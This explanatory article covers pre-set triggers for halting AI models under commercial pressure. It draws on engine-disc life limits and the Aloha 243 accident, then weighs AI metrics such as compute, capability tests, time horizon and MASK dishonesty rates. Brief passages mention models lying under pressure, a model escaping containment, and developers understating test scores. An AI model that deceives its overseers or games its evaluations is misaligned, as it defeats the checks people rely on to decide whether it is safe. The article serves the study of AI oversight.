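# Pre-set triggers for halting or retiring AI models, and whether they hold under commercial pressure

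## What a pre-committed trigger is and why it is set in advance

A pre-committed trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, for stopping or retiring a system once a measured number passes a set level. The number is a proxy for a hazard that is hard to measure directly. Engineers use such rules for parts that wear out, and bank supervisors use them for failing banks. Since 2023, several AI companies have written them into their policies for their most capable models.

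Surgical scissors are a simple example. Intuitive's catalogue gives the curved scissors for its da Vinci surgical robot a fixed life of "10 uses". Intuitive programs this limit into the scissors, and the hospital discards them after the tenth operation, even if they still look sharp. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, lists a recall of eight instruments of another type that left the factory set to allow 30 operations instead of 10. The incorrect limit was the only reason the company gave for the recall.

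The use-by date on food works in much the same way. Shoppers should never eat food after that date, even if it looks and smells fine, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Best before and use-by dates*. The manufacturer picks the date on scientific evidence about safety and shelf life, as Food Standards Scotland's *Date labelling* explains. The two cases have the same parts:

| Part of the trigger | Surgical scissors | Use-by date |
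|---|---|---|
| Hazard: the harm to be avoided | An instrument fails during an operation | Bacteria cause food poisoning |
| Proxy: the easy number that stands in for it | Operations performed | Days elapsed |
| Threshold: the level at which action is due | 10 | The date on the label |
| Who takes the reading | The maker's programmed counter | Whoever opens the fridge |
| Action | Discard | Discard |
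| Override: a decision to carry on regardless | Difficult, since the limit is in the programming | Eat it anyway |
| Restart condition: what would allow use to resume | None | None |

The safety margin is the distance between the threshold and the level thought to be dangerous. If scissors of this kind began to fail at around fifteen operations (an invented figure), the margin would be five operations.

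The two cases differ in how easily someone can override the limit. Researchers for the Food Standards Agency found that people treat the date as a starting point and then smell, look at and taste the food, and that these tests regularly take precedence over the label, even several days after the date. They don't need anyone's permission to do this, whereas the hospital can't simply decide that a pair of scissors seems all right.

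It also matters who gains when the trigger fires. A company that sells scissors gains when hospitals discard them early. Surgical Instrument Service Co. sued Intuitive in 2021, alleging that the programmed limits forced hospitals to buy new instruments. A trial judge ruled for Intuitive, according to The Robot Report. An AI company that sets a limit on its own model, by contrast, loses money when the trigger fires, so outsiders should worry more about a threshold that is too high or an override that is too easy.

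### Why people bind themselves beforehand

Writing such a rule requires almost no sacrifice. Once the rule is triggered, stopping brings certain, immediate losses, such as a missed launch, idle staff or a lost customer, while the hazard is still only a probability. The people estimating that probability are often the ones who want to continue.

An example with invented figures shows why a sensible company might want to limit its own future choices. Suppose a company expects to finish a model in a year, and the model may pass a danger threshold. Releasing it would earn 10. A team inside the company can spend the year building safeguards that would make the release safe, at a cost of 2. Without safeguards, there is a 10 percent chance of an accident costing 60, an expected loss of 6.

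| Company's result | Safeguards built | Safeguards not built |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Company stops | −2 | 0 |

Suppose a company gets 8 from releasing a model with safeguards, 4 from releasing it without them, and 0 from not releasing it. If the year ends with no safeguards, the manager will release the model anyway, because 4 is better than 0. The team responsible for the safeguards can work this out a year ahead. It has other uses for its budget and will get its launch either way, so it builds nothing and the company gets 4. But if a binding rule set in advance forbids release without safeguards, the team can get its launch only by building them. It then does the work, the company gets 8, and the manager never has to stop the release.

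Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if the people who made it will later want to abandon it, even if nothing unforeseen happens. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses are built, protecting them is the best policy. Builders know this, so they build anyway, and the army engineers then put up the levees. Kydland and Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this paper, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the idea to monetary policy, bank regulation and taxation.

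In their two-period version, the public makes an early decision, x₁, and the government later sets a policy, π₂. A government that chooses π₂ when the time comes takes x₁ as given, because the houses are already there. It therefore ignores how the expectation of π₂ affected x₁. Choosing late is as good as choosing early only if that effect is zero, or if the change in x₁ does not change the final result. In the AI example, x₁ is the team's decision about safeguards, and the effect accounts for the whole gap between 4 and 8.

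Kydland and Prescott wrote that the problem is "not due to myopia". The manager above is not short-sighted and has her probabilities right, but she decides too late to influence the team. For the same reason, a rule that nobody believes can do harm. If the team expects a waiver and the manager enforces the rule anyway, the company gets 0, which is less than it would have had with no rule.

A second pressure, which the model leaves out, is to lower the estimated chance of an accident. In the example, releasing without safeguards is the better choice whenever that chance is below one in six, or about 17 percent. Suppose an honest estimate is 20 percent, so the right decision is to stop. Anyone who can argue the estimate down to 15 percent reverses that decision, and if the accident has never happened, there may be no data to settle the argument. Setting a threshold earlier, on a number people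 can read directly, avoids having that argument when the decision is due.

Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, apply the reasoning to banks. Supervisors might announce that they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5 percent of its assets. But if they are free to decide each case, they'll be tempted to keep a failing bank open to avoid the expense of liquidating it. Bankers who expect this let their capital run down, and more banks get into trouble. A rule that forces supervisors to act gives bankers a reason to keep their capital well above 5 percent.

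Whoever fixes a rule gives up the chance to act on what they learn afterwards. Some of the discarded scissors would have been good for another ten operations. Buol and Vaughan describe a river that seldom floods and sweeps away the homes of people who had ignored no warning. Under a rule of no relief, those people get nothing. A rule can provide for different circumstances, but only for those its writers thought of. Buol and Vaughan accept that discretion may do better where conditions are uncertain and where officials have the independence or the reputation to make their threats believable. With AI, the uncertainty is very great, which favours discretion, but a company under commercial pressure has little of that independence.

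### Training, release and four ways to stop

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text, images and other data. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can track a language model's progress by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by training it on chosen examples or rewarding good answers. Throughout the process, they run evaluations, which test what the model can do, including anything dangerous. They then release the model to customers or the public, although their own staff may already be using it. Training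 produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

"Stopping" can therefore mean four different things, with very different costs. A company can decline to start a training run, which is cheapest because it has not yet spent the money, but with no model to test, it has to rely on a forecast. It can halt a run that is under way, which leaves expensive chips idle and a half-trained model that is awkward to evaluate. It can finish the model and withhold the release, when it has paid for nearly everything but earned nothing from the model. Or it can withdraw a model already in use, which also imposes costs on customers who have built products on it.

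These actions also guard against different hazards. The first Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, separates deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one (Anthropic, 2023). A thief might steal the weights, or the model might escape during internal use. Withholding a release does little to reduce these containment risks.

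Companies have not promised all four. METR, a non-profit that works on AI evaluations, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight contained conditions for halting deployment and seven for halting development. Amazon and Naver had only the first kind, and Magic, a maker of coding models, had only the second. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic was most cautious about promising withdrawal. If a model in use turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks, but it expected that in most cases it would not have to withdraw the model from anyone.

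### How AI companies came to adopt triggers

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, then called ARC Evals, which was advising several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September, and a week later METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general case. People who think AI is extremely dangerous and people who think it is too early to worry could both accept a rule that depends on test results, because the first group would expect it to restrict development soon and the second would expect it to require little beyond the testing. METR added the condition that the evaluations be sufficiently accurate, and conceded that the science behind them was very new. The compromise depends on that accuracy, because if the tests miss a dangerous model, the people who gave up a moratorium in exchange for the rule get nothing in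 return.

Anthropic's first policy had every part of a trigger. The hazard was a catastrophe directly caused by a model, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One proxy was the model's success rate on a list of tasks involving autonomous action, with a threshold of 50 percent overall. Anthropic would run the tests itself, at set intervals during training and every three months. If a model came close to the next level of risk before the matching security was ready, Anthropic would pause training until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, an unusual commitment in a safety document and one that directly addresses commercial pressure. An override allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI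 recklessly towards catastrophe, after consulting governments. The board could also amend the policy, and Anthropic has since weakened the promise to pause.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to a set of promises at a summit in Seoul. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each framework would define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached them. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

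The Seoul commitments are incomplete as a trigger because they are voluntary and companies choose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". Still, they led companies to publish policies, now usually known as frontier safety frameworks, and METR counted twelve by March 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that would call for new safeguards. Naver and Cohere, which had both signed in Seoul, were among the three without them, although the Seoul text permits other kinds of threshold.

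Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He called it an if-then commitment, a term he took from another paper. The developer commits that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or development until they are. In his example, the "if" part, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. He suggests a chance of more than 10 percent, for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" part is that the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists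 would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

The difficulty is in reading the "if". The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment, and see whether they succeeded in making and releasing a weapon. Nobody can run that. Karnofsky describes a series of cheaper substitutes:

- Volunteers attempt comparable laboratory work with a harmless pathogen.
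- A human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel, which shows where advice helps most and supplies questions for later tests.
- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology.

The last kind of test is the cheapest and most common. It is much easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on it is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which the "then" part takes effect when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it. The developer accepts some false alarms, each of which gives people inside the company a reason to argue for an override.

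From the start, both Karnofsky and METR allowed a company to stop complying if a rival that follows no such rules is close to building something more capable. METR's version is stricter, because the company must first exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe. The clause is there because a company that pauses may lose its lead to a less careful rival. But it again gives managers the choice described in the payoff example. In a crowded industry they will nearly always have a rival to point to, and a team that expects them to use the clause has less reason to build the safeguards in time. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wanted regulators to take over the rules that proved workable, and thought this might be possible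 in as little as about two years.

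## How fixed limits retire equipment, and where they fail

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already enforces rules of this kind in civil aviation. It requires engine manufacturers to set a life limit for every part whose failure is likely to be hazardous, and airlines must remove the part when it reaches that limit, whatever its condition. These parts include the heavy metal discs that hold the compressor and turbine blades. A disc that breaks up at full speed can send fragments through the engine casing.

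### How engineers set the life of a disc

Repeated starting and stopping wears a disc out. On every flight it speeds up and heats up, then slows down and cools, which stretches and relaxes the metal around its holes and slots. After thousands of flights a crack can start there, a process engineers call low-cycle fatigue. Mechanics can't watch this happen in an installed engine, so they count flight cycles. One cycle is usually one complete flight, from engine start to shutdown.

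The FAA's *Guidance Material for Aircraft Engine Life-Limited Parts Requirements* (2009) gives manufacturers a method for turning the count into a limit. They start with engine power over a typical flight and work out the speeds, temperatures and pressures inside the engine at each stage, then calculate the stress at each weak point of the disc. Laboratory tests show how many cycles the metal survives before it cracks. That number varies a great deal between pieces that look identical, so the limit is based on the weakest discs and set at the count where 1 disc in 1,000 would have a crack about 0.03 inches (0.76 millimetres) long. The FAA can then reduce the limit by a "safety factor", depending on what it thinks of the manufacturer's methods and experience.

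A crack of that size doesn't yet break the disc, and the life that remains is the safety margin. Where the manufacturer has no fuller analysis of surface damage, the FAA asks for a margin of at least 3,000 flights, or half the disc's approved life if that is shorter. Operators may not use any of this margin by flying past the limit. Discs on Honeywell's TFE731, a small jet engine, last between 3,000 and 20,000 cycles and cost $60,000 to $200,000 each, according to the maintenance firm Duncan Aviation.

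The count is a good proxy only if real flights resemble the one the engineers assumed. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to keep comparing recorded flights with the assumed one, examining discs that have come out of service, and reassessing if, for instance, an engine's new owner uses it differently. A manufacturer can avoid much of this work by assuming the most damaging flight from the start. Assuming a realistic flight allows a longer service life, but the manufacturer then has to do more to show that the assumption still holds.

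Counting cycles also can't detect a flaw that was in the metal from the start. Engineers historically assumed that discs had no such flaws, but some discs in service turned out to have them, such as brittle inclusions in titanium. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Aircraft Engine Standards for Engine Life-Limited Parts* (2007) kept the existing life limits and added a requirement that designs allow for flaws. The FAA was still working out the details for titanium when it issued *Damage Tolerance for Material Anomalies in Titanium Life-Limited Turbine Engine Rotors* (2023). The extra calculations can shorten a disc's permitted life, but the FAA does not intend them to keep any disc flying past its limit.

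### What a loose proxy costs

How early the limit falls depends on how closely cycles track damage. In an invented example, a type of disc has a median life of 20,000 cycles, meaning half the discs have a detectable crack by then. The lives follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.2, about two-thirds of the discs crack between 16,400 and 24,400 cycles. If σ is 0.4, that range widens to 13,400 to 29,800 cycles.

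On a bell curve, 1 value in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 standard deviations below the middle. The limit is therefore:

limit = 20,000 × e^(−3.09σ)

This gives about 10,800 cycles when σ is 0.2, and about 5,800 when it is 0.4. The median disc is equally strong in both cases, but at the lower limit the airline scraps it with 71 percent of its life unused, because nobody can tell it apart from the few discs that are about to crack. If a disc costs $100,000, the lower limit raises its cost from about $9 a flight to about $17.

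Now suppose the designers believe σ is 0.2 when it is actually 0.4. They set the limit at 10,800 cycles, which they take to be 3.09 standard deviations below the middle. Because the standard deviation is twice what they believe, the limit is only 1.55 standard deviations below, and about 61 discs in 1,000 crack before reaching it.

| σ the designers assume | True σ | Limit in cycles | Discs per 1,000 that crack before the limit | Unused life of the median disc |
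|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 10,800 | 1 | 46% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 5,800 | 1 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5,800 | Practically none | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 10,800 | 61 | 46% |

A loose proxy is safe if its users know it is loose, but it costs them about $8 a flight. Users who overestimate the spread pay the same amount. If they underestimate it, they save that money but get 61 times as many cracked discs.

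The safety margin of 3,000 flights keeps some of these discs from bursting, since a crack has to grow before the disc bursts, but the same mistake makes the margin less reliable. The designers would expect about one disc in a million to crack more than 3,000 flights before the limit, when in fact about 9 in 1,000 would. A crack that old could use up the whole margin before the disc is retired.

Engine manufacturers can estimate how much the lifetimes of parts vary because they can test metal until it breaks, as many times as they are willing to pay for. AI developers have no comparable record of failures to check their test scores against. The engine example therefore suggests that they should assume the scores predict failure only loosely, and accept a threshold that looks wastefully early.

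### Inspecting each disc instead

The US Air Force wanted to use the service life that was being wasted under the fixed limit. Harris (1987) pointed out in *Engine Component Retirement for Cause* that, by the limit's logic, 99.9 percent of discs were leaving service too early. Harris managed a project at the engine manufacturer Pratt & Whitney to develop an alternative for the F100, which powered F-15 and F-16 fighters. The Air Force had more than 3,200 of these engines. Under the new system, called retirement for cause, it would retire each disc when an inspection found damage in it.

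When an engine comes in for overhaul, mechanics take it apart and inspect each disc at the places where cracks tend to start. They retire a cracked disc, unless a repair is possible and worth the money. If they find nothing, they do not assume that the disc is sound. They assume that it has a crack just small enough for the inspection to have missed. Engineers calculate how many cycles this imaginary crack would need to break the disc, and divide the answer by a margin:

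interval until the next inspection = cycles needed to break the disc ÷ margin

If the crack would need 8,000 cycles and the margin is 2, the disc goes back into service for 4,000 cycles before mechanics inspect it again. The margin is partly an economic choice, because a large one would make the Air Force spend a great deal on taking engines apart, while a small one would risk failures in service. For the F100, the maintenance schedule already fixed the intervals, so the engineers calculated whether each disc could safely last until its next scheduled maintenance.

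The method works because cracks grow much more predictably than they start. In the four alloys that Harris's team studied, the longest time before a crack appeared was at least ten times the shortest, but the slowest crack took only about twice as long to grow as the fastest. If those ranges run from three standard deviations below the middle to three above, a 1-in-1,000 limit would fall at about 31 percent of the median life for starting, close to the loose case in the example, and about 70 percent for growth. The Air Force had switched to a tighter proxy by measuring something closer to the hazard.

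The old rule could waste most of a disc's usable life. In one test, a compressor disc that would normally have been retired at about 5,000 cycles ran for another 6,100. The engineers then deliberately made flaws in it and spun it for 21,000 more, until the disc next to it failed, bringing the total to more than six times its nominal life. This was only one disc, and Harris conceded that the team had tested too few full components for statistical proof. The team relied instead on about 110 tests of smaller specimens.

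By 1987 the Air Force had put 28 types of F100 part under the new system. Harris projected that it would save $966 million between 1986 and 2006. He also credited it with about 46 percent of a further $656 million expected from longer intervals between overhauls, bringing the total to more than $1.2 billion. These figures were forecasts by the company that had developed the method. *A systems engineering design of a retirement for cause life management process*, a thesis on a US Navy engine, also forecast savings, of $270 million from four parts.

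In exchange, safety now depends on the inspection. Retiring a good disc by mistake wastes the price of the disc, but returning a bad one to service can destroy the engine, and an F-16 has only one engine. In the example with a margin of 2, a disc with a crack just too small to find gets one useful inspection, at 4,000 cycles, because by the next, at 8,000, it is already breaking. If inspectors miss one in ten cracks of the size reached by 4,000 cycles, one in ten of these discs will fail in service. A margin of 4 would give them three chances to find the crack. If they missed one in ten each time and the misses were independent, only 1 in 1,000 of these discs would fail.

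Repeated inspections may not be independent, because whatever caused the first miss can cause the next. The FAA notes that the chance of finding a crack depends on how clean the surface is, the condition of the equipment, and the inspector's eyesight, attention span and training. To rely less on people, the Air Force installed eddy-current machines, which pass small electric currents through the metal and detect how a crack disturbs them. Mobility Engineering's *Eddy Current Inspection System* traces these machines to the retirement-for-cause programme of the 1980s. In the laboratory trials, Harris's team also had a separate group inspect the specimens using the normal overhaul procedures, without knowing the test results.

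According to Edwards Air Force Base, cracked rotating parts have caused no catastrophic engine failures in the field since the inspections began, although this claim comes from the inspection shop.

The Air Force still kept some fixed limits. Where its analysis showed that many parts would probably be cracked by a certain age, it retired them all without inspection, as it did with the original high-pressure turbine. The maintenance plan also ended at 12,000 cycles, or roughly 25 years of service.

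Retirement for cause also changes when people decide to retire a disc. With a fixed count, they decide before the disc enters service. With inspection, someone has to decide again at every overhaul, while the owner waits to have the engine back. The Air Force's inspectors had the support of a central depot and years of research, which a small airline with a full timetable lacked.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

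On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its cabin skin and structure tore away. The decompression swept a flight attendant overboard, and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots landed on Maui. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose *Aircraft Accident Report* is the source of these details, concluded that Aloha's maintenance programme had missed failed bonding and fatigue damage in the fuselage.

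The aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, or one every 24 minutes in the air. Each time it climbed, the cabin pressure stretched the fuselage, and each time it descended, the metal relaxed. Cracks in a fuselage therefore depend mainly on the number of flights. But Aloha scheduled its heavy inspections by hours. Its interval of 15,000 hours looked cautious, because Boeing recommended 20,000. In a letter on the accident, the NTSB compared the rates of flying behind the two numbers, and the conversion reverses the impression:

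| | Boeing | Aloha |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between heavy inspections | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Flights per hour, approximately | 1.5 | 3 |
| Flights between heavy inspections | 30,000 | 45,000 |

To match Boeing's interval in flights, Aloha would have needed an inspection every 10,000 hours. The FAA had approved its programme anyway.

An error of this kind can do more harm than misjudging the spread. Suppose the discs in the earlier example, with σ correctly set at 0.2, had a limit in hours that the designers calculated by assuming 1.5 flights an hour. An airline that made 3 flights an hour would keep them for 21,600 flights instead of 10,800. That is past their median life, and about 650 in every 1,000 would crack before the limit.

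The hours were only part of the problem. On early 737s, Boeing joined overlapping panels of fuselage skin with glue and three rows of rivets, and the glue was supposed to carry the load. *Boeing 737-200*, the FAA's case study of the accident, explains that the gluing process was unreliable and some areas never bonded properly. Moisture got in and corroded the joint, which loosened more of the glue and shifted the load onto the rivets. Stress concentrated at the sharp edges of the rivet holes, so small cracks started at many neighbouring holes. Such cracks are hard to find and can suddenly join into one long one. Counting hours or flights would not have measured how well the glue had set at the factory or how much salt air had reached it.

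As a backup, Boeing's engineers expected a long crack to stop at reinforcing straps, so that a flap of skin would open and let the air out safely. Because anyone would notice such a flap, the special inspection programme for older aircraft excluded this thin skin. But many small cracks in a row tend to defeat that protection, as the NTSB told the FAA after the accident.

Airlines had reported corrosion in the joint since 1970, and Boeing stopped using the design in 1972, but the older aircraft kept flying. In 1987, after cracks had turned up in several joints on other 737s, Boeing urged airlines to inspect all the joints of this kind. The FAA made the inspection compulsory for only two of them, which did not include the one that failed on Flight 243. An FAA employee later testified that those two were statistically more likely to crack, and that the agency had also considered how much work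 the inspections would take.

Aloha had inspected and repaired one of the joints it was required to check. After the accident, investigators found cracks in that joint that the required eddy-current test could have detected at the time of the inspection. The records were incomplete, so they couldn't establish whether the airline had done the test badly or not at all. The mechanics had little formal training in such methods.

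They were also short of time. Boeing expected a heavy inspection to keep an aircraft on the ground for a few weeks, but Aloha split it into 52 packages and did some of the work during overnight checks. According to the FAA's case study, the NTSB called this "an inappropriate way to assess the overall condition of an airplane" and said that mechanics and inspectors knew each aircraft had to be ready for the next day's flights. Finding a crack meant cancelling flights, and the schedule left little time to look for one. Commercial pressure could therefore keep an aircraft flying without anyone at Aloha deciding that it was too valuable to ground.

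Outsiders were poorly placed to correct this. Boeing had assessed Aloha's maintenance and warned the airline about the deteriorated condition of its most-flown 737s, but it discussed the findings only with Aloha, and the FAA's inspector could not see them. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin and popped rivets along the joints of almost every other 737 in Aloha's fleet. The NTSB thought the pilots and mechanics had come to see these signs as normal. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but told nobody until afterwards.

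### Limits for ageing aircraft

The first rules after the Aloha accident tied repairs to the number of flights. The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) described FAA proposals for 56 compulsory modifications to the 737 at about 75,000 flights, and 31 to the 747 at about 20,000. The Aloha aircraft, a 737, had exceeded its threshold by nearly 15,000 flights. The FAA's March 1990 rules on metal fatigue applied immediately to 115 older Boeings in the United States. Airlines had four years to comply, at an estimated cost of $142 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

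These rules replaced or strengthened known weak points but did not set an age at which the whole structure had to stop flying. Scattered cracks like those Aloha had missed could still appear elsewhere. In December 1999, the FAA (1999) asked an advisory committee to draft a rule barring large airliners from flying beyond a fixed number of cycles without an ageing-aircraft programme. The final version, the FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010), came eleven years later, 22 years after the accident. It covered more than 4,000 aircraft in the United States, according to AINonline (2010).

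Under this rule, manufacturers must set a "limit of validity" for each type of aircraft, in flights or hours. Engineering data support the maintenance programme up to that limit. Beyond it, nobody has shown that the usual inspections are enough to prevent widespread fatigue. A manufacturer can therefore set the limit without knowing when the structure will fail, as long as it knows how long its evidence supports the maintenance programme. The same approach could suit hazards that are less well understood than metal fatigue, including those from AI models, because it ties the limit to the tested range.

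Airlines can fly an aircraft past the limit only if the FAA approves an extension, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Finalizes Rule to Prevent Fatigue on Aging Aircraft* (2010). The airline therefore has to persuade a regulator that does not share in its profits, and the aircraft stays on the ground until the FAA agrees. Aloha had met much less resistance when it spread out its inspections.

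The rule gave manufacturers between 18 and 60 months to set the limits, and airlines between 30 and 72 months to adopt them, depending on the aircraft type. The FAA did not order anyone to scrap an aircraft, as AVweb noted, but airlines might retire older ones rather than pay for the approvals and extra maintenance an extension would require.

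## Choosing what to measure in an AI model

An airline can retire an engine disc after a set number of flights because engineers know how repeated flights crack metal, but nobody has an equivalent count for AI models. Developers and governments have instead tried six kinds of measurement, from the size of a training run to the opinions of a company's staff. The size of a training run is available earliest, but it is only loosely connected to any particular hazard.

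### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. A developer can estimate it before starting:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computers do about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

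*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives two legal thresholds of this kind. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risks". A US executive order, no longer in force, placed requirements on companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model in the example is above the first threshold and below the second. A company over either threshold could continue if it met the extra requirements, so neither was a rule for stopping.

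Compute is a proxy for a model's general capability, so it is only an indirect measure of any hazard. Scaling laws predict how far a model's perplexity will fall as its developer adds data and compute, but they don't predict which dangerous skills will come with the improvement.

Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, and GPT-5 was the more capable model. A compute threshold set between the two would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to GPT-5.

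Developers can also save compute through distillation, training a model on the recorded reasoning of a stronger one. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the safety policy of Grok's developer, xAI, describes this as a highly effective way to reproduce advanced capabilities with far less computing. A small training run is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, though compute is still useful for deciding which models to test first.

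### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A capability test starts from a threat. For biological weapons, xAI worked with outside specialists to list the steps where an attacker would need help, such as obtaining restricted materials or growing a virus in the laboratory. Testers then look for questions that measure skill at those steps. They usually switch off the model's safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

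xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results from several biology tests beside those of human experts:

| Test | Grok 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments (VCT) | 61% | 22% |
| Working out why a laboratory procedure failed (ProtocolQA) | 79% | 79% |
| Finding the mistake in a written procedure (BioLP-bench) | 37% | 38% |
| Planning difficult genetic cloning | 46% | 60% |
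| Reading figures from biology papers | 34% | 77% |

If a company promised to stop when its model outperformed experts in biology, whether the model had reached that point could depend on the test. Grok 4.1 far outscored experts on the virology test, but scored less than half as well as they did on questions about figures from papers. To choose the right test, the company would have to say in advance which missing skill was holding attackers back, and that requires knowledge of weapons programmes that most AI developers lack.

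The human scores are uncertain too. xAI cautions that the scores probably understate what experts can do on problems they know well. It still added filters that block certain chemical and biological questions in response to the results.

Five months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported that the new model scored 67 percent on cloning, above the experts' 60 percent. The accompanying text still states that the model does worse than humans on that test. A rule that automatically compared the two scores would have detected the change.

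xAI once considered a numerical limit on the virology test. A draft policy from xAI (2025) contained a placeholder of "X% (e.g. 15%)", beside the 22.1 percent that expert virologists average. The draft discussed the limit together with safeguards, so xAI may have meant it for a model with its protections switched on. By December 2025 its policy limited how often a model answers restricted questions, and set no maximum score for what the model knows.

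Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, but developers can run them on unfinished versions, and a well-placed threshold can give some months' notice of a dangerous capability. In March 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). Google had not concluded that the model had reached the dangerous level, but thought a version released within the next few months might. It responded by speeding up its work on safeguards.

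A low score can also mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company ran capability tests on its coding model with search and other tools because it expected them to raise the scores. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could leave the tools out. Even a thorough test covers only the threat its designers had in mind.

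### Time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own. Length means the time a task takes a skilled human, so a model with a two-hour horizon may do the work in minutes. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has the model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which shows the model's success rate falling as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

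The curve has this form, where H is the horizon, t is the length of a task and β is how steeply success falls:

odds of success = (H ÷ t)^β

If H is four hours and β is 1, the model's odds of success are even on a four-hour task (50 percent), 4 to 1 on a one-hour task (80 percent), and 1 to 2 on an eight-hour task (about 33 percent). Its 50 percent horizon is four hours, but its 80 percent horizon is one hour, so a threshold of "two hours" needs a stated success rate.

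The hazard here is a model that works for long periods without supervision, for instance on AI research or a multi-stage cyberattack. Time horizon measures whether a model can keep going and correct its own mistakes, which short test questions don't, and its scale makes sense to people outside the field. METR can also track it from one model to the next, which gives some basis for a forecast.

Measuring a model's time horizon is expensive, because timing a 40-hour task means paying a skilled person, and preferably several, for a week's work. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks, METR needs longer ones to measure it, and the readings for the most capable models are in dispute. METR also has to use tasks it can score reliably, and real projects are often less clearly defined. A long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence about biological weapons risk, because a single good answer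 might be enough to help an attacker.

### Pass rates on behaviour tests

Developers can also measure what a model tends to do. In its December 2025 policy, xAI set "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as a condition of deployment. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model lies under pressure. xAI uses it to assess the risk that people lose control of a model.

Testers first put the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, and record its answer. They then ask about the same fact without the pressure, to find out what the model believes, and compare the two. xAI calculates the rate as follows:

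dishonesty rate = questions where the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it ÷ all questions

A model can't count as lying on a question where it has no consistent belief. If a model had consistent beliefs on 700 of the 1,000 questions and contradicted half of those beliefs, its lying rate would be 35 percent. Making its beliefs less consistent could lower the rate without making the model more honest.

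The limit was already in xAI's August 2025 policy, and these are the rates the company has reported since then:

| Model | Published | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
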